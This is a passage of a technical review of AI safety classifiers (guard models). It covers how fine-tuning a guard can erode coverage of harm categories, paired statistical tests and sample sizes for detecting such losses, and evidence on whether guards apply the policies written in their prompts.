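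A milder case appears in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), whose safety classifier was trained in two phases. Between two checkpoints in the second phase, mean F1 over seven datasets rose from 0.774 to 0.779, while F1 on the "Toxic" dataset fell from 0.303 to 0.285. The Toxic score returned to 0.301 at the next checkpoint, so the drop may have been noise. The paper measures forgetting as the percentage change in F1 from the end of one phase to the end of the next, so a drop of 0.018 is 6% for a dataset that starts at 0.303 but under 2% for one that starts at 0.986.

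Two measures of forgetting are standard when a model is trained on a sequence of tasks. Backward transfer is the effect of later training on earlier tasks, and the forgetting measure is the gap between peak and final accuracy. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports both for chat models. Qwen3 with ordinary training had a backward transfer of −18.5% and a forgetting measure of 18.5%. For a guard, the tasks would be harm categories, and an average over them could hide losses in a rare category, just as overall recall does.

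Measuring forgetting also requires a result from before the new training. *BabelSafe* (2026) trained a guard on a set of rules, updated it with more rules and then compared the two groups. Recall on the original user queries was 0.99 for both groups, and recall on responses was 0.49 for the older rules and 0.50 for the newer ones. The updated guard handles both groups about equally well, but this doesn't rule out forgetting, because recall on the older rules may have been higher before the update. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) uses a more suitable design. It subtracts the base model's score from the fine-tuned model's score for 235 fine-tuned chat models and analyses the results by safety category.

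### A paired test

A sound before-and-after test runs the base guard and its derivative on the same items with the same prompt. The tester first uses a set of safe items to choose a threshold at which the derivative's false-positive rate matches the base guard's, then applies that threshold to every category, as it would be in use. On a separate set of unsafe items, the tester calculates recall for each category and counts decision flips in both directions. The tester also counts outputs that contain neither verdict separately, because a missing verdict is a different failure from a wrong one.

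McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether the flips in a category could be chance. Let *b* be the number of unsafe prompts that the base guard caught and the derivative missed, and *c* the number that the derivative caught and the base guard missed. Prompts on which both guards agree don't affect the result:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the example above, recall on the rare category fell from 80 prompts in 100 to 30. If the derivative missed 55 prompts that the original caught, and caught 5 that the original missed, the statistic is 50² / 60, or about 42, which rules out chance for practical purposes.

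When there are few flips, an exact version of the test works better. If training caused no net change, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Five losses and no gains then have a two-sided probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%, and six losses and no gains have 3.1%. A category therefore needs at least six flips for the test to reach significance at the 5% level.

McNemar's test detects only a net change. If a derivative stops flagging 20 prompts and starts flagging 20 others, the statistic is zero, although the two guards disagree on 40 prompts. The prompts it stops flagging may all be of one kind, such as indirect references to suicide, so a good report gives both counts and some examples.

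Testing many categories also produces false alarms. With 14 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 51% even if nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by 14, limits that chance to 5% but makes real losses harder to confirm. A category with no gains would then need at least ten losses to reach significance.

### How many prompts a category needs

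In a category with 16 prompts, each miss lowers recall by 6.25 points. The per-category results for WildGuard in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) move in steps of 6.25 or 10 points, which implies 16 or 10 prompts per category. With 16 prompts, the exact test reaches significance only at a net loss of at least six prompts, or 37.5 points, so a guard could lose a quarter of its recall in a category without a significant result.

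A perfect result on so few prompts is also weak evidence. If a guard misses a share *p* of a category's prompts, the chance of no misses in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest plausible miss rate, roughly 3/*n*. For 16 prompts, this shortcut gives about 19% and the exact calculation gives 17%. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes 299 prompts with no misses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gets the same number for harmful outputs from chat models and traces the method to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

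| Prompts in the category | Effect of one miss on recall | Highest plausible miss rate after no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.25 points | 17% |
| 50 | 2 points | 6% |
| 100 | 1 point | 3% |
| 299 | 0.33 points | 1% |

Testing both guards on the same prompts reduces the number needed to detect a moderate loss. Suppose that, of all the harmful prompts, 14% are caught only by the original and 4% only by the derivative, so recall falls from 0.90 to 0.80. An 80% chance of detecting this drop at the 5% significance level takes about 140 prompts, compared with about 200 per guard if each is tested on different prompts. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which tested chat models that use software tools, had about 252 results per condition and could reliably detect only differences of at least 10 to 13 points. Its tests were unpaired, and repeated runs of the same scenarios made the true uncertainty larger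 than calculated. Rewording one self-harm prompt twenty times would also lead to underestimating the uncertainty, because a guard that misses one version will probably miss others.

The choice of prompts matters as well as their number. Kaur calculates how strongly a result favors one hypothesis over another, and the same reasoning applies to guards. If a guard that kept its ability would catch a prompt 90% of the time, and one that lost it would catch the prompt 10% of the time, a single catch multiplies the odds that the guard kept its ability by nine. If both would catch it 90% of the time, the result provides no evidence. A test made up of blatant requests for suicide methods may miss a real loss, because a guard that lost some ability may still catch them. The set should therefore include prompts that the base guard only narrowly catches.

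### How repeatable the measurements are

Even with enough prompts, repeating the training can change the result. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small chat models on two ordinary instruction datasets and measured how often each model complied with 440 unsafe requests. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which affects things such as the order of the training examples. In the most extreme case, the same model, trained on the same data with the same settings, complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. The benchmark has only ten requests for each of its 44 categories, so differences within a category would be even harder to interpret.

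Some variation appears without fine-tuning. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four chat models, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words). Between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, produced different verdicts across these settings. At temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most probable word, the range was 5% to 12%. Part of this variation came from the language model Larsen used to judge the answers. Self-harm prompts were the most stable and copyright requests the least, although there were only 15 self-harm prompts.

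The choice of benchmark and judge can reverse a conclusion about whether fine-tuning made a model less safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four chat models on five datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four benchmarks. After training on school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered unsafe prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard 3, the main judge, labelled many of those meaningless answers unsafe.

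All three studies measured chat models, and some sources of noise are smaller for guards. A tester can read a guard's verdict from the two logits, with no random choice of words and no second model to judge the answer. The choice of benchmark and the training seed still affect the results. McNemar's test compares two sets of weights, so a developer who plans to release one derivative can test just that one. A researcher who claims that a type of training reduces coverage of a category needs to repeat the training with several seeds, because a single run can't separate the effect of the data from that of the seed.

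## Whether a tuned classifier still reads the policy in its prompt

A classifier may flag self-harm because it learned in training to label such text "unsafe", or because it is applying a policy in its prompt that prohibits self-harm. Distinguishing the two requires changing the policy, as in this invented example.

| Policy in the prompt | Message | Guard relying on its weights | Guard applying the written policy |
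|---|---|---|---|
| Lists self-harm | Request for a suicide method | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Self-harm deleted | Request for a suicide method | Unsafe | Safe |
| Ban on discussing rival banks added | Question about a rival bank | Safe | Unsafe |

Real guards do some of both. The gap *d* between the two verdict words depends on the text *x* and the policy *P*, and it can be split into two parts:

*d*(*x*, *P*) = *a*(*x*) + *r*(*x*, *P*)

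Here *a*(*x*) is the gap with an empty policy, and *r*(*x*, *P*) is the change the policy text makes to it. A guard reads its policy to the extent that *r* depends on which rules the policy contains.

Suppose further training lowers *a* from 1 to −2 for self-harm messages. If a rule against self-harm still adds 2.5, it raises the gap to 0.5, and the derivative flags these messages whenever the rule is in the prompt. If the rule adds nothing, the gap stays at −2 however the developer words the rule, and the derivative misses them. To recover the category, the developer then has to retrain the derivative or lower its threshold, but lowering the threshold also makes it flag other text.

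### How Llama Guard learned to apply a list

Inan and colleagues wanted Llama Guard to classify each conversation using only the categories in its prompt, so they altered its training examples. In some examples, they removed a random number of unviolated categories from the prompt without changing the label. In others, they removed every violated category and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorize a fixed meaning for each one, such as O3 for Criminal Planning.

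Removing violated categories from the prompt is the most effective way to make the model read the policy. In the tiger conversation, deleting Criminal Planning changes the correct answer from "unsafe" to "safe", although the conversation is the same. A model that ignores the list will give both versions the same answer and get one of them wrong.

Meta's one-versus-all results suggest that Llama Guard uses the category list in its prompt. A guard that ignored the list would rank the prompts in the same order in every test, so it couldn't put self-harm at the top in one test and weapons at the top in another. If such a guard scored all harmful prompts alike, its AUPRC for self-harm would be about 0.013, the share of self-harm among the unsafe prompts. Llama Guard scored 0.842 on self-harm and between 0.692 and 0.944 on the other five categories.

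Further training doesn't necessarily preserve a classifier's ability to use the policy in its prompt. If every new example carries the same policy, the policy text gives no information about the label, so a model that ignores it can reach the same training loss as one that uses it. The model may still use the policy after such training, but the training data doesn't reinforce this.

### Changing the policy text instead of the weights

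Changing only the prompt leaves the weights as they were, so it avoids forgetting, and putting the old policy back restores the old verdicts. Different customers can also use different policies with one copy of the model. But the model may not follow a new policy well enough.

Inan and colleagues tested two kinds of prompting on OpenAI's moderation set of 1,680 prompts. Zero-shot prompting gives the classifier the new category names, with or without descriptions. Few-shot prompting adds two to four examples per category, including safe examples that look harmful.

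| Method | AUPRC on OpenAI's moderation set |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with its own policy | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with descriptions and examples | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.856 |

With examples in the prompt, Llama Guard outperformed OpenAI's service on OpenAI's data. But it achieved most of that score before any adaptation, because the two policies prohibit much of the same content. The new categories raised the score by only 0.010, which is weak evidence that the model was applying them. On ToxicChat, the same weights scored lower with the dataset's definitions than with Meta's policy, although different teams measured the two scores.

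A policy unlike ordinary content moderation is a harder test of whether a classifier reads its prompt. In *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, celmore25 gave Llama Guard 2 two custom categories, politics and competitors of JP Morgan. The model labeled a sample conversation "safe" even though the user in it asked about savings rates and then about Goldman Sachs.

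A member of Meta's Llama team replied that synthetic training data had made Llama Guard 2 more adaptable to the categories in public moderation datasets, but that it might still generalize poorly to very different ones. The score for "unsafe" was 0.020 with the rule's original wording. A fuller rule that named Goldman Sachs as a competitor raised it to 0.148, an increase of about 2.1 in log-odds. Adding an explicit note to the conversation that it engaged with a competitor gave 0.202. The text therefore affected the score, but the verdict at the default threshold was still "safe" even when the prompt contained the answer.

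In its reply, Meta recommended fuller guidelines, a different threshold, retrieval of outside facts, and further fine-tuning on the custom policy. Fine-tuning, which is how most derivatives are made, gives up the main advantage of changing only the policy text.

### Deleting only the violated rule

The most direct way to test whether a classifier reads its policy is to delete the rule that a conversation breaks and leave the conversation unchanged. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran this test in *LPG* on three systems. Two were the same general model, Qwen3-4B, with and without its thinking mode, in which it writes out reasoning before answering. The third was DynaGuard-8B, a guard that *DynaGuard* (2025) presents as able to apply user-written policies.

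Li and colleagues used DynaBench, DynaGuard's own dataset, in which each conversation comes with an average of 13.8 rules and as many as 91. They first removed the whole policy. All three systems then passed nearly everything, so accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points and F1 fell below 6%. DynaGuard-8B's decisions evidently depend on the policy in its prompt.

They then took the unsafe items and deleted only the rules that each item violated. The correct verdict became "safe".

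| System | Verdicts that switched to "safe" |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% |

DynaGuard-8B kept flagging most of the items under rules that no longer prohibited them. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on policies has "eroded" an ability that general models retain. Their experiment can't establish this because it has no measurement from before the fine-tuning, when the model might also have scored 36%. They don't name the model DynaGuard-8B was trained from, and they tested no untuned model of its size. Qwen3-4B can't be the parent because it has half as many parameters.

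The 64% for Qwen3-4B also needs care, because a verdict can switch to "safe" only if the model flagged the item to begin with. The number of violations a model caught follows from its F1 and its error rate *E*, as a share of all test items:

caught = F1 × *E* / (2 × (1 − F1))

On the version of DynaBench that Li and colleagues modified, this gives 7% of all items for Qwen3-4B, 18% for DynaGuard-8B and 21% for the thinking mode. If the switching rate covers only items that each system had flagged, Qwen3-4B's rate is based on far fewer items than the other two, and those items are probably the most obvious violations. If the rate counts every "safe" verdict after the deletion, a model that seldom flags anything can score well without using the policy in its prompt.

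The thinking mode is a fairer comparison because it caught at least as many violations as DynaGuard-8B, and it still switched far more often. But its advantage may come from the written reasoning. It also took about 7 seconds per item, compared with 1.1 for DynaGuard-8B.

Li and colleagues also shuffled the order of the rules, which shouldn't change the verdicts. On GuardSet-X, another policy dataset, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, the largest drop of the four systems tested. Qwen3-4B fell from 75.6% to 72.8%. DynaGuard-8B was still slightly more accurate than Qwen3-4B after shuffling, and its verdicts were more consistent across orderings (86.7% against 79.6%), so the result doesn't show that specialized training made the guard worse than a general model.

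Comparing models of equal size better indicates what the training did. On the original DynaBench, DynaGuard-4B had an accuracy of 71.8% and Qwen3-4B 56.9%. Li and colleagues then shuffled the rules for half the items and, for 30% of the unsafe ones, deleted the violated rules and changed the label to "safe". DynaGuard-4B fell to 59.5%, while Qwen3-4B rose to 63.1%. Part of that rise comes from the relabelling, which favours a model that flags little. But DynaGuard-4B's 12-point drop suggests that it had learned patterns in DynaBench that did not depend on the exact rules.

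The training data may matter more than fine-tuning itself. Li and colleagues trained their own guard from Qwen3-4B on about 40,000 examples, each with a newly drawn and shuffled list of four to ten rules, sometimes with rules added from another dataset's policy. A version that answered without the intermediate reasoning steps they designed reached 68.1% on the modified DynaBench, five points above untuned Qwen3-4B. The deletion test motivated the guard's design, but they did not report how often the guard switched to "safe" in that test.

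*AdaGuard* (2026) extends Meta's 2023 method from a short list of harm categories to the full set of rules that an agent violates. Its dataset pairs changes in the rules, or in an agent's behaviour, with the resulting changes in which rules the agent breaks.

### Image guards trained on one policy

Image guards allow a closer before-and-after comparison. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* introduces SafeEditBench, which pairs unsafe images with edited versions that lack the harmful detail. Human annotators labelled each image under five policies. L1 permits everything. Under L5, which prohibits even a kiss, 59% of the images are unsafe.

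The study trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model for images and text, on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. It compared ordinary fine-tuning on supplied answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training favours those with the correct verdict. The table gives accuracy for L1 and F1 for the others, in per cent. The last row is QwenGuard-7B, an existing image guard.

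| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuned on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Fine-tuned on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 |

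Fine-tuning on L1 produced a model that passed every image under every policy. This is unsurprising, because every L1 training label was "safe" and always answering "safe" fits that data perfectly. Fine-tuning on the strict policy did much less damage. The L1 score fell by 6.8 points (about eight images) and the L2 score by 1.4, while the L3 and L4 scores improved slightly.

Reinforcement learning changed the other scores less than fine-tuning did, but the model also learned less from it. Training on L5 raised the L5 score by 2.5 points with reinforcement learning and by 14 with fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning on L1, which allows all the images, the model passed only half of them. Some of reinforcement learning's advantage in retention may come from changing the model less.

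QwenGuard-7B scored 84.6 on the benchmark that matches its training data and 43.6 on UnsafeBench, a separate set of harmful images. The study presents this difference as over-specialization. But the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 41.7 on UnsafeBench, so the overall score there did not fall. Scores for the individual categories did move, in both directions:

| UnsafeBench category | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | QwenGuard-7B |
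|---|---|---|
| Violence | 69.1 | 50.0 |
| Illegal activity | 37.5 | 25.2 |
| Deception | 33.9 | 23.0 |
| Political | 23.3 | 12.2 |
| Spam | 23.0 | 3.7 |
| Hate | 24.5 | 26.3 |
| Self-harm | 55.3 | 59.6 |
| Sexual | 35.5 | 51.2 |
| Shocking | 47.2 | 74.2 |

QwenGuard-7B's average score rose by two points, but it did worse in five of nine categories. On SafeEditBench it scored 32.8 overall, against 48.7 for the untuned model. (The five scores in the earlier table average 36.1 and 49.3, a slightly smaller difference.) It fell furthest behind the untuned model under the two most extreme policies. It passed only 16% of the images under the policy that allows everything, and it scored 18 points lower than the untuned model under the strictest. A guard that gives much the same verdicts under every policy would produce this pattern.

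A model trained with reinforcement learning on QwenGuard's training data scored 71.8 on the matching benchmark, 62.4 on UnsafeBench and 45.6 on SafeEditBench. It scored much higher than QwenGuard on the two outside benchmarks, but still three points below the untuned model on SafeEditBench.

The amount of the decline caused by training depends on which model QwenGuard was tuned from. The study uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the untuned baseline but doesn't state that QwenGuard started from it. The older Qwen2-VL-7B scored 36.7 on SafeEditBench, so if QwenGuard started from that model, training lowered its score by only about four points.

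### Adding rules to BabelGuard

BabelGuard-7B, the guard in *BabelSafe*, is a more favourable case. Its developers held back a random 10% of the safety rules and trained a base guard on the rest. They then made a derivative by training the base guard further on the held-back rules, mixed with about five examples for each old rule, a method called replay.

After the update, the guard scored about the same on old and new rules. *BabelSafe* presents this as evidence against forgetting, but doesn't report the guard's score on the old rules before the update.

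It does give the earlier scores for the new rules, and these scores measure how far written text can replace training. The table shows F1 on test items for the rules the developers held back.

| Condition | Direct requests | Disguised requests | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update, no rule in the prompt | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Before the update, rule in the prompt | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
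| After the update, rule in the prompt | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The guard clearly used rules it had never trained on. With the rule in its prompt, it caught more violations and raised fewer false alarms, so the gain did not come merely from flagging more content. The rule text accounted for a little under half of the total improvement on direct requests and about two-thirds on responses.

BabelGuard-7B needed the policy text much less for rules in its training data. Without any policy in the prompt, the finished guard still had an F1 of 0.95 on direct requests and 0.88 on disguised ones. *BabelSafe* attributes the guard's stability partly to its reliance on the rules in its prompt, but these scores suggest that its weights already encode most of what it needs to classify requests. The replayed examples may better explain its steady results on old rules. BabelGuard's instructions also ask for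 a general safety verdict when the policy is empty, so the high scores without a policy are not an error. Testing its separate verdict on rule violations with the policy text deleted would show how much that verdict depends on the text.

### The argument that a written policy makes retention unnecessary

If a guard takes its policy from the prompt, a developer may not need the derivative's weights to hold the old categories at all. The argument rests on four premises:

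1. A developer can write down every rule that matters.
2. The guard bases its verdict on the written rules.
3. A guard that reads a rule can recognize violations of it without having trained on examples.
4. Further training leaves both of these abilities intact.

If all four hold, the developer can recover any old category by listing it again.

Written rules leave a lot undecided, which is a problem for the first premise. In *BabelSafe*, human annotators were given a rule and a chatbot response, and their individual judgments matched the dataset's label only 72.6% of the time on deliberately borderline cases and 88.1% on direct requests. A base guard's training labels contain thousands of decisions about where a rule stops applying, and a sentence in the prompt can't reproduce them all. Some rules also require outside facts, such as which banks compete with JP Morgan. A developer can partly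 answer this objection with longer rules and examples, but they make the prompt longer.

DynaGuard-8B's verdicts after the violated rule was deleted, and QwenGuard's under the policy that allows everything, are evidence against the second premise. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading general models and five guards with configurable policies, and found them "far from reliable" at applying rules in the prompt, especially when rules depended on one another or defined new concepts. Checking each rule separately helped. A guard's explanation does not prove that it applied the policy, because a model's stated reasons can be only weakly connected to its decision, as *ConsisGuard* (2026) points out. The paper argues that a guard's reasons should follow from the policy and its verdict from those reasons.

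Systems that reason before answering, such as Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, may support the second premise. In *BabelSafe*'s tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, which reasons over a supplied policy, caught 72% of disguised harmful requests, while Llama Guard 3 8B caught 3%. However, OpenAI's model had the relevant rule in its prompt, and *BabelSafe* describes supplying rules only to guards built for custom policies. OpenAI's model also took an average of 13.3 seconds per item, compared with 0.11 for Llama Guard 3, a delay that is hard to accept in a filter that must run before every reply.

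The results on rules held back from training test the third premise most directly. BabelGuard-7B caught 77% of direct violations when the rule in its prompt was unfamiliar, and 99% after training on that rule. The premise is therefore partly true, but a developer who relied on the prompt alone would have missed 23 violations in 100 instead of one. *DynaGuard*, which describes a guard built to apply policies supplied at use, also says that the model "will need to be updated as new use cases emerge".

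The fourth premise is true by definition if the developer never changes the weights. For a derivative, it assumes much of what the argument is meant to prove. The base guard learned in training both to read a policy and to recognize the harm that a rule describes, and further training can weaken either ability. Under this argument, a developer therefore still has to test whether the derivative kept the ability to apply a list, rather than whether it kept each category.

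The test needs no new conversations. The developer takes harmful items from the base guard's categories and runs both guards on each item twice, once with the violated rule in the policy and once without it. If removing the rule changes the base guard's verdicts but not the derivative's, training has made the derivative less responsive to its policy. For categories that the derivative now misses even with the rule present, the developer can try a fuller description and a few examples before deciding that only retraining will restore coverage.

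## Learning a new policy quickly versus keeping the old one

Developers can expect to retrain a guard quickly, because a base guard already separates harmful text from harmless text and further training mainly has to move that boundary to fit the new policy. This should take far fewer examples than teaching a general language model to moderate from scratch. An optimist might also argue that if the guard needs little new data and already labels most of it correctly, training will barely change its weights, and it will still detect what it could before.

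The first step has direct experimental support. The second doesn't follow from it, and few experiments have tested it.

### Llama Guard's head start on ToxicChat

The argument that a safety classifier needs less data than a general model to learn a new policy goes back to the paper that introduced Llama Guard. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ToxicChat's training data, and did the same with Llama 2 7B, the general model it was built from. Llama Guard did about as well with 20% of the data as Llama 2 did with all of it. ToxicChat's January 2024 release has 5,082 training examples, so 20% is roughly 1,000.

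*LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) lists an AUPRC of 0.81 for Llama Guard and 0.78 for Llama 2 when both were fine-tuned on all the data. The AUPRC of the paper's own Llama 2 classifier varied by 0.05 across three ToxicChat training runs with different random seeds, so the 0.03 difference could be noise, and the saving in data is the stronger result.

Some of that saving probably comes from Llama Guard having already learned the prompt layout and the two answer words, rather than from its ability to recognize harm. Llama 2 couldn't produce a valid verdict before training, so it had to learn the format from some of its ToxicChat examples. A control model trained to answer in the same format on an unrelated task, such as spotting spam, would show how much of the saving comes from the format alone.

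Inan and colleagues report the fine-tuned model's results only on ToxicChat. Before this fine-tuning, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.945 on Meta's own test prompts, but the paper gives no overall or per-category figure for afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that Llama Guard has a head start in learning a new policy, but not whether it retains the old one. Inan and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they invite other researchers to explore Llama Guard's "cross-taxonomy behaviors and trade-offs".

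A later example has the same limitation. The revised version of *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy et al.) lists a full fine-tune of Llama Guard 2 on BeaverTails, with an F1 of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 on that dataset. The comparison includes no results for the fine-tuned model on any other dataset.

### How a guard can learn quickly and still forget

A simple case shows what the optimistic argument gets right and where it can fail. Suppose training changes only the last layer, so that the gap between the two verdict words is *d* = *w* · *h*, where the vector *h* represents the input and *w* holds the trained weights. The guard sees one new example with label *y* (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and gives it a score *p*. One step of training at learning rate η then changes the gap for any other input *h*′ by

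Δ*d*′ = η (*y* − *p*) (*h* · *h*′)

If the guard already labels the new example correctly and confidently, *y* − *p* is close to zero and training on that example barely changes the guard. This is the strongest reason to expect the guard to keep its old policy, because a guard with a large head start makes few errors on the new data.

Fine-tuning changes the weights through examples where the base guard's output differs from the new label, and each of these examples also moves the scores of similar inputs in the same direction. Suppose a drug-treatment charity retrains a guard to allow questions about safe doses. The base guard scores such a question at 0.95, the new label is "safe", and the update lowers the score. It also lowers the score of a request for a fatal dose, because the two messages have similar representations. The derived model could learn the charity's policy from a few hundred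 examples but lose part of its self-harm coverage.

When training changes every layer, the same reasoning holds approximately for small steps, with a more complicated measure of similarity. Llama Guard's errors on ToxicChat were mostly misses, so correcting them meant raising scores. This suggests that training in Meta's experiment may have caused more false alarms than misses in the old categories. Nobody has published the test that would confirm this.

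### The Aegis derivatives on outside benchmarks

The closest thing to such a test is in *ExpGuard*, a paper that presents a guard for finance, medicine and law. It also reports results for Llama Guard and its two Aegis derivatives on a wide range of benchmarks. The table gives F1 for prompts, in per cent.

| Prompt benchmark | Llama Guard (base) | Aegis Defensive | Aegis Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
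| ToxicChat | 61.6 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 75.8 | 67.5 | 74.7 |
| XSTest | 82.5 | 77.7 | 80.3 |
| HarmBench | 67.2 | 77.7 | 70.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 75.3 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| WildGuardTest | 56.0 | 78.5 | 71.5 |
| ExpGuardTest (specialist) | 59.3 | 82.9 | 70.5 |

NVIDIA's Permissive and Defensive guards both scored higher than Llama Guard, the model they were derived from, on five of the seven sets. On the six sets of responses, the Permissive guard scored higher than Llama Guard on all six, and the Defensive guard scored higher on five and 0.2 points lower on the sixth. Scores this consistent would be very unlikely if NVIDIA's training had badly damaged Llama Guard's general ability to detect harm.

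These results don't show whether the derivatives kept the original's coverage in each category, because none of these benchmarks reports Meta's six original categories separately. A loss on self-harm could be hidden by gains elsewhere. Part of the gain in F1 probably comes from the derivatives' lower effective threshold. Both derivatives scored lower than the original on XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts designed to look harmful, and the Defensive guard's score fell more, as expected with a lower threshold.

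### A controlled study of small classifiers

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, October 2026 preprint) has much better experimental control, although it starts from general models rather than a guard. It uses two matched 400-million-parameter models from the Ettin family, with the same pretraining data and number of layers. One is an encoder, which reads the whole text in both directions. The other is a decoder, which reads from left to right and can generate text.

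The study compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and varied what the model learned to output:

- A classification head is a small new layer that produces one score for safe and one for unsafe.
- A generated verdict is a single word, as in Llama Guard.
- A verdict with a reason adds one sentence of explanation after the word, so the explanation can't affect the verdict.

The encoder can't write text, so it was trained only with a head. Each combination had 15 training runs with different seeds, except the two with reasons, which had nine. All the models trained on the same 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0. For comparison, Alderete and colleagues ran the same test prompts through Ministral 3 8B Instruct, a general model about twenty times larger, giving it instructions but no further training.

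The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of recall on unsafe prompts and recall on safe ones. Guessing scores 50%. The last column gives the share of harmless but harmful-looking OR-Bench prompts that each model flagged, so lower is better.

| Model and output | Training | Aegis 2.0 test | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, head | LoRA | 78.0 | 54.5 | 75.4 | 61.7 |
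| Decoder, head | Full | 80.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 53.3 |
| Decoder, verdict | LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0 |
| Decoder, verdict | Full | 81.3 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 45.7 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | Full | 82.6 | 68.7 | 86.3 | 34.2 |
| Encoder, head | LoRA | 82.6 | 63.8 | 79.1 | 37.9 |
| Encoder, head | Full | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 27.1 |
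| Ministral 8B, verdict | None | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.6 |

All eight small trained classifiers beat the larger model's generated verdict on held-out Aegis data, which resembles their training set, so a developer who tested only on that data would have preferred any of them. On WildJailbreak, a synthetic set that includes adversarially disguised prompts, they trailed the larger model by 8 to 23 points. They also flagged 27% to 66% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, while the larger model flagged 2% to 3% and still caught 94.7% of the toxic ones. Results on ToxicChat were mixed.

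The training data contained slightly more unsafe prompts than the test data (59.1% against 52.8%), which Alderete and colleagues suggest may have contributed to the false alarms. By the label-balance formula, that difference adds only about 0.26 to the gap between the verdict words' logits. That is enough to flip verdicts with scores between roughly 0.44 and 0.50, but it can't explain most of the false alarms.

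A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the four models with a classification head would still do worse than the larger model. On all three outside sets, their ROC-AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, was 0.026 to 0.343 lower. Alderete and colleagues also set the thresholds so that these models caught as many unsafe prompts as the larger model. The four models still flagged 11 to 33 times as many harmless prompts on OR-Bench as the larger model did.

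The study's results can't show whether a new threshold would help the other four models, because only their verdicts were recorded. The probabilities of the two verdict words would have supplied a score, but the researchers kept no trained weights, so it can no longer be computed. These four models also read only the first 128 tokens of each prompt, and 81.3% of WildJailbreak's adversarial harmful prompts are longer than that, so truncation may explain some of their misses.

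Adding a reason to the training data helped the decoder more than any other change tested. Under LoRA, it cut false alarms on OR-Bench from 66.0% to 29.1% and raised recall on toxic prompts from 81.8% to 88.4%. On the Aegis test, a fixed sentence of the same length did not improve accuracy, while a reason taken from another prompt with the same label produced 60% of the gain seen with the prompt's own reason. The content of the reason evidently matters, even though the model writes it after giving its verdict.

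All six researchers list an affiliation with Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems and has a commercial interest in which kinds of guard customers trust. However, the team fixed its main analyses before running the experiments, and its results show different weaknesses in small trained classifiers and large prompted models.

The main limitation of this evidence on retention is that both Ettin models began as general models. Before training, they scored 51.5% and 48.0% on the Aegis test, about the same as guessing, so they had no moderation ability to lose. Their weak results on outside data show that training on one safety dataset doesn't create broad coverage, but not whether similar training would narrow the broader coverage of a model derived from a safety classifier. The larger model's advantage may also come from its size or from having seen the test sets in pretraining.

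### Does LoRA forget less than full fine-tuning?

LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning, about 8 million against 396 million in the Ettin models, so it looks like a safer way to make a derivative. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) states the usual view in its title. Reviewing this work, Alderete and colleagues report that typical adapters trailed full fine-tuning on code and mathematics, so LoRA may forget less partly because it learns less. They also describe a 2025 study by Shuttleworth and colleagues in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning's accuracy but added new directions to the weights that caused forgetting.

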